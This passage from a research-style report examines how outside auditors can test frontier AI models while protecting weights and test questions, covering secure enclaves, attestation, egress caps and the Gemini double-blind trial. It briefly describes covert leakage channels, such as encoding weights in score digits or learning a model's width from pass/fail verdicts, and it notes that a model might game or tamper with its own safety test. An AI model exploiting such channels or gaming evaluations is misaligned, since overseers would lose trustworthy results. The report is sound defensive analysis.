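OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Most commercial providers now reveal at most the log-probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let users adjust the scores of tokens they choose. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much still leaks under these restrictions, using 32 open models whose dimensions are public. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right, and twelve were within 10%. For models above three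 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%.

The restrictions have therefore made an exact measurement approximate and expensive. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At a dollar per million tokens, three approximate numbers would cost over $200,000. That is far more than an ordinary testing allowance would cover, and a developer would surely notice the attempt.

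AL2, the middle access level, includes log-probabilities, so it would give auditors back some of what the providers removed. Developers could instead alter the log-probabilities. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing them just enough to hide a model's width without spoiling its answers. This would make them less useful for an audit, because auditors want them for their precision. Capping the number of queries seems a better fit, because extraction needs far more queries than most tests do.

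### Copying behaviour instead of weights

An outsider can also copy a model's behaviour without learning anything about its parameters, by collecting its outputs and training another model on them. This is called distillation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers transferred ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's behaviour on a particular task to a smaller model of their own. The copy is approximate, but making it requires neither access to the model's internal signals nor a security breach.

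The best-known allegation dates from 2025, when OpenAI said DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged misuse of its API, not illegal access. Any paying customer has API access, so an auditor who sends prompts to a released model adds very little to the risk the developer already accepts by selling it.

The situation is different for an unreleased model, a version without safety training, or a model's raw written reasoning, which customers can't normally see. Auditors often ask for all three. They also need to keep transcripts as evidence for their findings, and those transcripts could be used as training data. The taskforce suggests a contract that bans logging for distillation. The clause has to define banned logging by its purpose and volume, because auditors need to keep some records.

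### Weights that escaped from approved researchers

The LLaMA leak of 2023 exposed the weights themselves. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection, and cite a letter about the case from two US senators to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They class the leak as accidental exposure, which describes only Meta's part in it, since somebody presumably uploaded the files to BitTorrent on purpose.

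The case is good evidence against relying only on approving recipients. Every approved person had a complete copy, so any one of them could leak it through carelessness or dishonesty. The case is much weaker evidence about remote access, in which the auditor never holds the weights. But it helps explain why the taskforce rated read access to internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure.

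### Test questions that reach the developer

Outside access can leak the auditor's test, because questions sent through a developer's API may end up in training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts scores. They trained dozens of small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly perfect.

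The models had learned no mathematics, since their scores fell back to the starting level, close to zero, when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Making the models choose their words more randomly also cut scores, by a factor of up to 40 at 1,000 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, while further training on fresh data reduced that gain.

A more sensitive measure picked up even a single copy. Schaeffer and colleagues tracked $\mathcal{L}$, the model's error in predicting the text of the correct solutions, and fitted it to a curve:

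$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\cdot C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used in training and $R$ is the number of copies. $E(R)$ is a floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited computation, while $C_0$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the error falls towards it. The floor dropped from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a lower error than the floor for clean training. On this measure, one leaked copy improved a model more than unlimited clean training would, provided that the curve holds far beyond the range tested. One copy did not change the scores that an auditor would report.

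These results suggest that one accidental leak during an audit would do less damage than deliberate training on the questions. However, the models were thousands of times smaller than frontier systems and could solve almost none of the problems without memorizing them, so the experiment can't show how memorization and real ability combine. Copies of the questions could also accumulate if an auditor sends the same ones with every new release. The experiment didn't cover the risk that a model learns to refuse the exact questions on a safety test while still answering reworded ones.

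Evidence from models in actual use is older and less direct. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 open models with two public sets of mathematics problems. They checked whether each model predicted the original wording better than a paraphrase, and whether it could continue a problem word for word.

Xu and colleagues' finding of leakage in about half the models is weaker than Trask and colleagues make it sound. The leaked material was mainly practice questions that the benchmarks publish for training. Developers may use these, though Xu and colleagues want them to disclose it. Signs of leaked test questions were more scattered. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 25 problems from the MATH test set. The method can also miss leakage, because a model that has seen both the practice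 and the test questions can look much like one that has seen neither.

Both studies used public benchmarks, which can reach a training set through the open web, so they don't show how often private test questions have entered training data through a developer's API logs. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test prompts confidential. Rewording the questions can expose a model that has memorised them, but the reworded questions go through the same API and could be logged too.

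Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a model's provider without the provider's cooperation, so an auditor can't set them up alone.

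## Designs for remote access to model internals

A developer willing to cooperate can choose from several designs. The simplest keep the model on the developer's own servers and limit what outsiders can do with it. More ambitious designs put the model on a machine whose memory neither the developer nor the auditor can read, and let the auditor take measurements inside it.

### Using a model without holding a copy

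*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers let people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the model file, which they could copy. Under structured access, use controls determine who may use the model and for what, for example by vetting users or training the model to refuse some requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove those limits or building a copy without them.

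Releasing only part of a model doesn't have the same effect. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Some people couldn't use it at all, while others found substitute code online and could use it without restriction. Shevlane thinks partial disclosure works much better for facts, such as the number of warheads a country has. By the same reasoning, a developer can usefully redact some lines of an internal test report, but not some of a model's weights.

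Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse by customers, and the leading example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was available to approved users through an API. The proposal also covered academics running interpretability tests remotely on a private model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than customers have. It also raised the option of letting a neutral third party decide which uses to permit.

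Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to determine what researchers would need from such an interface. They sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information about it. They recommended that developers offer trusted researchers a "research API" that would show the model's raw score for each possible next token, allow at least basic fine-tuning, and keep old versions available. It would also provide information about which model was in use and how the developer had trained it, and include families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Stable versions are important to auditors because they can't repeat a test on a model that the developer has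 replaced.

The recommended features don't include access to activations, although Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability work often requires reading and changing them. Omitting activations was reasonable in 2023, when the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about whether interpretability would ever be good enough for evaluating models. It still looks reasonable for some audits, since the best tools in *AuditBench* didn't need access to a model's internals.

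### Running an auditor's code beside the model

A fixed list of functions can't cover every test, and researchers who study model internals often want to insert their own calculation at a chosen point in the model. NNsight, an open-source Python library, lets them do this remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic service that hosts open models too large for most university groups to run.

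A researcher might write a few lines of code that add to the activations at the model's fortieth layer and save the model's resulting answer. NNsight records these operations and sends the record to NDIF's servers, which run the operations while the model processes the researcher's prompt. The servers then return the values the researcher marked for saving.

An auditor could do a lot of white-box work this way. But NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public, so it has little reason to stop anyone from saving a layer's weights instead of its activations. A developer hosting a closed model would have to check what the auditor's code computed and what it sent back. If the developer did this itself, it would also see the auditor's test. Trask and colleagues name a related approach as a next step for their double-blind evaluations, in which software runs recorded code while hiding the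 model's architecture.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

A secure enclave can hide the test from the developer, but only if the auditor can check remotely what the enclave is running. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains (TEE stands for trusted execution environment). Newer chips can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary AI software can run inside. Purely cryptographic methods are still far slower. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

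Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who don't trust each other can come to rely on the same machine:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so outsiders can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip.
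2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.
3. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test.
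4. The enclave creates another pair of keys for communication and puts the public one in its report, beside the hashes. Both parties then know that their encrypted connection ends inside this enclave, and not in some other machine that is passing on its report.
5. Each party sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the signed report has to include it. Without the nonce, an operator could present an old report from a time when the machine was running honest software.
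6. Each party checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. To find out what to expect, it can compile the published source code itself. This only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Otherwise the hash would show that the software was fixed, but not which software it was.
7. The developer releases its weights, and the auditor its questions, only if everything matches.

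In the last step, the weights can be encrypted before they are sent across the internet. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design in which a separate key server holds the key to the weights. The server checks the enclave's report and then encrypts the key so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

If the machine's operator secretly adds a line of code that copies every prompt to a log, the program's hash changes and the report no longer matches the expected value. The key server then does not release the key. The auditor sees the same mismatch and does not send its questions.

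### When the code is also secret

Both parties need to know what the software does before they approve it, but the software can also contain secrets. The code that runs a leading model reveals how the model works, and an auditor's scoring code may reveal what the test is meant to detect. An ordinary confidential virtual machine doesn't solve this problem, because it hides its contents from the machine's operator but is designed on the assumption that the programs inside it don't need protection from one another.

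Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design keeps the developer's secrets out of the software. The enclave runs a generic loader, which anyone involved can inspect, and the model's architecture arrives encrypted along with the weights. The disadvantage for an audit is that the same loader can run many different models, so its hash proves only which loader is running. An auditor needs separate evidence that the developer has supplied the right model.

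Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code. Software checks that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. They reason that such basic operations are public and that a company's secrets lie in how it combines them. Before uploading the real model and test, the parties can exchange mock versions so that each can make its code work with the other's.

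Restricting code to a list of approved functions should stop hidden code from opening an outside connection, but the enclave still has to release a result. An auditor's hidden code could use ordinary arithmetic to encode part of the weights in the last digits of a test score. The list is also meant to exclude functions that leak the developer's secrets, but it's hard to see how checking functions individually could rule out every harmful combination, so someone has to control the released results too.

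*Auditor in a box* proposes a different use of an enclave, which might suit unpublished test results better than model internals. An open-source language model runs inside the enclave and carries out agreed checks on a developer's private data. For example, an auditor could have it search thousands of confidential transcripts for successful attacks and receive only a count. The auditor would then depend on how accurately the model interprets the data. Because the model is public, a dishonest developer could also experiment with its own copy beforehand to find wording that the model tends to misread.

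### Who still has to be trusted

An enclave reduces the number of people an auditor has to trust, but the auditor always has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The lowest layers of software on a chip are closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues think this risk is limited because every customer gets the same low-level software, so an operator can't alter it for one victim. A party can also reject chips running versions it considers too old.

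ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is more cautious in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). It says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. Researchers have broken enclaves by tampering with the hardware, so security also depends on who has physical access to the servers.

The approved software is a larger target. A system's "trusted computing base" consists of the parts that everyone has to assume are sound because nobody can verify that they are. *Confidential computing*, a technology brief from the Swiss NCSC, the country's cybersecurity centre, says that this base must be as small as possible. Running a whole operating system in the enclave makes large models practical but is hard to reconcile with that requirement, because it gives an attacker many more programs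 in which to look for a flaw.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes one way to limit the amount of software that must be trusted. A small loader decrypts weights and prompts, passes them to the processor that runs the model, and encrypts the answers before they leave. The rest of the serving software changes often but handles only encrypted data, so a bug there can't expose the contents. Not all AI processors supported confidential computing at the time, so Anthropic still relied on its computing suppliers to secure their buildings and the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

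*Confidential Inference Systems* presents an early sketch of a design to protect Anthropic's weights from theft and its customers' data from exposure. The paper leaves interpretability research and fine-tuning out of its scope, and the design would need changes before an auditor could use it for much more than prompting. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's own build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them, so the company could read the auditor's analysis code. But Anthropic raised the possibility of letting other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. An auditor with its own key server could keep its questions encrypted until it had approved the software that would process them.

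Where the developer keeps its key also affects security. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could change the access policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run a key server on its own machine, which it then has to secure, or generate the key inside an enclave so that it never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, models that need either of the two highest security levels defined by the think tank RAND effectively require a key inside the enclave. They also warn developers to cancel the access of retired enclaves, because otherwise an attacker can start an old version with a known flaw and the key server will still accept it.

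Few auditors will compile an operating system to check its hash, but they can ask someone else to. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes supporting such checks with signed endorsements and public logs. Auditors may accept weaker checks. In the trial with Google's Gemini model, for instance, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

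### The glass-box architecture

An enclave that only runs a model and returns its answers allows only black-box testing, though with better secrecy. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes "de facto glass-box" access, in which the auditor receives signals from the model's internal computations but never the raw parameters. The architecture consists of confidential computing hardware, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" through which the auditor requests measurements, and an egress pipeline that limits what data can leave.

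Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, describes the same kind of architecture in a white paper. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists the signals this architecture would offer. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used for a prototype, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The last column gives examples of how an auditor might use each signal.

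| Signal | What the auditor learns | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | The numbers the model computes at chosen layers | Running a probe that looks for signs of deception |
| Representation steering | How the answer changes when the auditor alters the activations | Testing whether a suspected concept really affects behaviour |
| Expert-routing analysis | Which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token | Finding parts that become active only on unusual inputs |
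| Input gradients | How a small change to the input would alter the output | Searching automatically for prompts that defeat the safeguards |

Fine-tuning isn't on the list, which is a serious gap for dangerous-capability tests because fine-tuning was the most reliable way to bring back suppressed abilities. Bucknall and Trager's research API has the opposite gap, offering fine-tuning but no access to activations. An auditor would ideally have both.

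A standard interface would let an auditor write a test once and run it on models from several developers. Developers could assess the risk of a known set of measurements in advance instead of reviewing each new program from scratch. However, a standard interface would be less flexible, since an auditor who follows an unexpected lead may need a measurement that it doesn't offer.

The threat model (the assumptions about who might attack and how) has to be broader than the one for ordinary confidential inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the network and storage, and that each party treats the others as possible thieves. Encryption and attestation suit that threat, but they don't stop an auditor, or someone using an auditor's stolen login, from making permitted requests and piecing together the answers. In the glass-box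 design, the egress pipeline is meant to limit that risk, not eliminate it.

Checking exported data can expose the auditor's secrets. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the Pour Demain design restricts and monitors exported data. If the developer's staff read every export, they will see the results and may work out the questions, so the test will no longer be double-blind.

The ICML paper describes three deployment topologies, which are different ways to set up the system and distribute trust. The aim is to get as many developers as possible to take part, since a developer that rejects one arrangement might accept another. At least three decisions affect how much each side has to trust the other: who runs the machine, who holds the keys, and who approves exports. Who runs the machine may matter least, because in the system Trask and colleagues describe, the party that launches the enclave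 can switch it off but has no other special powers. The power to approve exports seems much harder to share, because whoever has it can either read the results or block them. Exports could be approved by a neutral body that both sides accept, or by software that both sides have inspected.

Only part of this exists. The ICML paper calls the confidential-computing layer "production-ready", a more favorable assessment than ANSSI's, but says the instrumentation layer still needs to be implemented and tested. It proposes a pilot facility of limited scope. Pour Demain has built a prototype that covers part of the instrumentation layer. The prototype ran vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reading activations, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside secure enclaves. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it also demonstrated the access controls.

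The prototype shows that auditors can take such measurements on a very large model inside an enclave, although the model ran more slowly. It's weaker evidence that the system prevents leaks, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and nobody had a reason to steal them. A developer will want to see a determined attacker try to extract secrets from such a system before putting an unreleased model into it.

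*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports a solid academic consensus that secure infrastructure can support deeper outside scrutiny. It adds that implementations so far fall short of what is possible.

### How much may leave

The simplest egress control is a cap on how much data can leave. Anthropic says it might also build a limit on outgoing bandwidth into its loader. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular company's system.

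Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, so the weights take up 2 terabytes. If no more than 1 gigabyte can leave each day, copying all the weights would take

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{parameters}\times 2\ \text{bytes}}{10^{9}\ \text{bytes per day}} = 2{,}000\ \text{days},$$

or about five and a half years. In 20 days, a thief could take 1% of the file. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each, at some cost in quality, would need 500 days. Ten auditors with separate allowances, or ten stolen logins, could copy the uncompressed file in 200 days between them, so the cap should apply to the model as a whole and not to each account.

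Activations are bulky too. If each layer of the model produces 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes each, then a test of one million tokens produces

$$8{,}192\times 2\ \text{bytes}\times 10^{6} \approx 16\ \text{gigabytes}$$

from a single layer. Exporting them would use up more than two weeks' allowance, and a hundred layers would produce 1.6 terabytes, nearly as much as the weights themselves. The auditor therefore has to run its analysis inside the enclave. A probe that reads one layer and gives each token a four-byte score would reduce those 16 gigabytes to 4 megabytes, which fit easily under the cap. But the auditor has to decide beforehand what to compute, and can't take the raw data home to look for patterns that nobody expected.

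A data cap that protects the weights does very little against distillation, because text is compact. At roughly four bytes per token, a cap of 1 gigabyte per day allows 250 million tokens, or 250,000 answers of a thousand tokens each. A small fraction of that might be enough to copy the model's behaviour on a particular task. The developer could set a much lower limit for text, or keep transcripts inside the enclave and release only scores and a few excerpts. But a limit strict enough to make copying hopeless could also leave auditors without enough evidence for their findings.

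Very little data can reveal secrets about a model's design. For example, anyone who receives a complete set of activations for a single token can count them to find the model's width. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs them can be highly sensitive.

Even an enclave that returns only "pass" or "fail" can leak such a number. If an attacker knows that a model's width is a multiple of 64 and no greater than 16,384, there are 256 possibilities. An auditor's program could secretly use each verdict to answer a yes-or-no question about the width, halving the possibilities each time and identifying the width in eight runs. No practical cap on the volume of output would prevent this. The developer would need assurance about what the auditor's code computes, either from a reviewer both sides trust or from an interface that offers only measurements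 whose results the developer has agreed to reveal.

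## Trials, speed measurements and security tests of enclaves

Much of the practical experience with enclaves in AI auditing comes from trials run with OpenMined, a US non-profit founded in 2017. It develops PySyft, an open-source Python library that lets one organisation run approved code on another's private data or models.

OpenMined tried its software on online platforms before it turned to AI developers. After the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, more than 120 governments, companies and civil society groups formed the Christchurch Call to counter extremist content online. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial the coalition ran in 2023 with Dailymotion, a French video platform. Outside researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive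 videos. The company put its records on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up records in the same format, so that they could write and test their code. Dailymotion reviewed and approved the code, then let it run on the real data. The test found that the algorithm did not favour such videos. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in similar projects.

The researchers never saw the data, which spared both sides a long legal review. But this arrangement protects only the company's secrets. Dailymotion knew the question and the code in advance and could have refused to run the code. The researchers had no technical proof that the records were complete. Beers and Toner leave safeguards against a company deleting records before an audit to future work.

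### The 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK institute

A private safety test must keep the developer's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions secret from the developer. OpenMined tried to do this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe this was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

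Each side kept its material on its own servers. A third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, combined an AMD processor that encrypts its memory with an H100, the first AI chip to offer an enclave. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, then submitted the code with rules for how the enclave could use each input and who would get the output. Both organisations reviewed all of the code and could check the enclave's attestation. Once they approved the test, the model and the questions went to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

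With everyone involved on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. (Beers and Toner give a looser figure of "under two hours" for the run.) People spent the other 27 minutes agreeing on what to run, although the model was tiny and nothing was at stake. Testing a real model would need to involve lawyers and security staff, who are unlikely to all be free for the same half-hour.

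In the test, the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which is harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with an unreleased Claude model. Participants found the process showed them too much technical detail, and suggested something as simple as the padlock icon browsers use to mark a secure connection.

Beers and Toner concluded from the Dailymotion project and this test that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers, and that only engineering work remains before the method can handle the largest models. The evidence was thin, since neither Anthropic nor the institute had entrusted anything confidential to the system. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support in *PySyft used for first double-blind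 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and two auditors tested it separately through PySyft. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

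AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts per language and 12,000 private ones for official tests. AVERI drew on a reserve set that no model had ever processed, so the prompts could not have leaked through an earlier test. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had also limited the number of people who knew them. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely within the working groups that defined the hazards and the violation criteria, which had included AVERI staff.

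Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the auditor gathers its questions and scoring code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One party launches the enclave, for instance on a cloud machine, and pays for it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation and checks which software it is running.
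4. The parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test, unless a standard interface makes this unnecessary.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any secret passages redacted. The enclave does not run anything yet.
6. Each party reads the other's redacted code and sends the enclave its approval.
7. Once it has both approvals, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

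A tool called syft-restrict checks the redacted passages when a party submits them. The code in these passages may call only functions on an allowlist of operations that can't send data out of the enclave.

The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The processor's TDX technology encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. Google sent the model's weights into this machine at startup. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand, decrypted the responses afterwards, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either auditor's run, and neither auditor saw the weights.

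#### Where the trial fell short of its design

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that parts of Gemini's code used Google's own functions instead of ones from open-source libraries, and that replacing them would have been too much engineering work for the project. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code and the allowlist did not cover all of it, limits that AVERI knew about and accepted.

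This gap is significant because, for any code the allowlist did not cover, AVERI had to rely on Google's assurances and on whatever else in the enclave blocked outgoing connections. The program that ran Gemini communicated through a local channel inside the machine, which needs no network. That probably made an accidental leak less likely, but it does not replace checking the code.

AVERI also could not fully verify the operating system, Google's Confidential Space. Its source code is open, Google publishes the hashes that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But every build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can compile the source and get an identical file. Google also developed the model and owned the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report.

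Isaac and colleagues' announcement said that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The trial supports a weaker claim, that accidental contamination became very unlikely because the prompts never passed through an ordinary API. It does not show that Google would have been unable to get the prompts if it had tried. Trask and colleagues report no attempt to break the system, and half of the report's 30 authors have a Google affiliation.

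They also speculate that an enclave could guard against a model that tries to tamper with its own test. They write that if the model changed its weights or the surrounding software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But they describe the enclave as measuring each layer of software as it loads, so a later change would go unnoticed unless something took a new measurement during the test.

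#### What the participants published

The participants published the method but no scores. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises AVERI's report on the pilot, written by Carly Tryens. AVERI took no payment for the work and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore can't tell how safe the model was. Outsiders also can't compare its results on the reserve prompts with its results on AILuminate's public ones, which would have been the best way to find out whether keeping the prompts secret made any difference. Publishing only the gap between the two scores would have revealed very little about either party's secrets.

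A confidential report to the developer also carries some risk for the auditor, because describing the failures in enough detail for Google to fix them may reveal what some of the prompts were about. The enclave can't prevent this, so the auditor has to decide how much detail to include.

As in 2024, the human work took longer than the computing. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Reviews may become quicker when an auditor returns to a developer whose code it has already approved, but any change to the code that runs the model would need another review.

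Other bodies are preparing similar work. MLCommons has used Google's Confidential Space to test encrypted medical imaging models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026), the two will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no developer or model, so it is a research plan rather than another trial.

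The centre, since renamed CAISSI, has a clear use for the method. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. A Scale executive stressed that the questions must be new to the models, because models learn to do well on widely distributed tests. Scale has run about 30 leading models on the questions. Unless those models ran in an enclave or on the tester's machines, their providers' servers have received the questions in readable form.

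### What an enclave costs in speed

The reports on the 2024 and 2026 trials both put the slowdown from an enclave at less than 5%, but neither team measured it. The figure in the Gemini report comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the chips. The 2024 test could not have shown whether that figure is right, because immature software accounted for most of its 71 seconds.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured performance on eight B200s, chips from the generation after the H100. They work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing a small slowdown, but their comparison is fair. They ran the same models from the same disks on the same machine, and changed only whether the processor and the AI chips were in confidential mode.

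| Work | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, with well-tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Running a model on one chip, with unmodified software | About 35–39% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the chip's arithmetic. The lost time goes on communication, because the machine has to encrypt whatever passes between the main processor and the AI chips, or from one AI chip to another. Each time the processor hands a chip a piece of work, it takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A language model needs many such handovers for every token it produces. In a simulation with 181 of them per token, the extra time for the handovers alone comes to

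$$181 \times (15.7 - 3.45)\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2{,}200\ \mu\text{s}.$$

The full delay was larger still. A step that normally took 2,644 microseconds took 6,358 in confidential mode, about 2.4 times as long. But when Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a single piece of work, confidential mode added only 4% to the time.

An auditor who only sends prompts can use this shortcut, but one who wants to read or change activations partway through the model often can't, because most tools for this insert their own code between the recorded steps. White-box audits in an enclave may therefore run closer to the slow speed. Asad and Grunseid measured ordinary use and training, not interpretability tools, so the size of the slowdown is a guess. Even at 2.4 times the normal running time, a ten-hour test would take a day, which would be acceptable for an audit but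 far too slow for a commercial service.

Fine-tuning should also be practical, because the attacks that Che and colleagues ran needed so few training steps that a 10–13% slowdown would hardly matter.

Speed figures from less careful comparisons may be unreliable. In one early run, Asad and Grunseid recorded a 16% slowdown for work that actually slows by about 2%, because an earlier job had left the chip in a bad state. Confidential mode also makes slow software harder to diagnose, because it turns off precise timers and performance-tracing tools that could leak information about protected data. For the older H100, they cite a separate study that traced the delay to the same encrypted control channel, so their software advice probably applies to that chip too, though their percentages may not.

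### When a model needs many machines

The Gemini trial used a small model, Flash-Lite. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 80 billion at one byte each. If all of Flash-Lite's weights were in the chip's memory, the model must be within one of those limits, depending on how Google stores the weights. The published hardware description therefore reveals a rough upper limit on the model's size, which developers often keep secret.

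One machine with eight B200s can hold a much larger model. It has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each, but not at two. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to exceed this capacity and need clusters of enclaves, which they name as their next milestone but have not yet tested.

With a cluster, the auditor has to verify every machine, because a single one running altered software could expose whatever passes through it. The auditor also has to make sure that the connections between machines are encrypted. Encryption hides only the content of the traffic, and after the 2024 test Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about the model. They called for research on this before anyone scales up. The cluster's owner could observe this timing, whereas most of the traffic in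 the Gemini trial stayed inside one machine. It also becomes harder to settle practical questions such as how to schedule a long test across many enclaves and who pays for the computing time.

None of these studies measured how much encrypted transfers between machines slow a model down. Asad and Grunseid explain why these transfers are harder to make fast, but they tested only one machine. Their results suggest that the slowdown will grow. Moving from four chips to eight roughly doubled it, and the extra delay for each handover grew from about 12 microseconds on one chip to about 31 in an eight-chip group. The slowdown shrinks as the model's answers get longer, and it was too small to measure when the model worked with very long texts. Tests that need only one-word answers would be slowed most.

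### Attacks on the hardware

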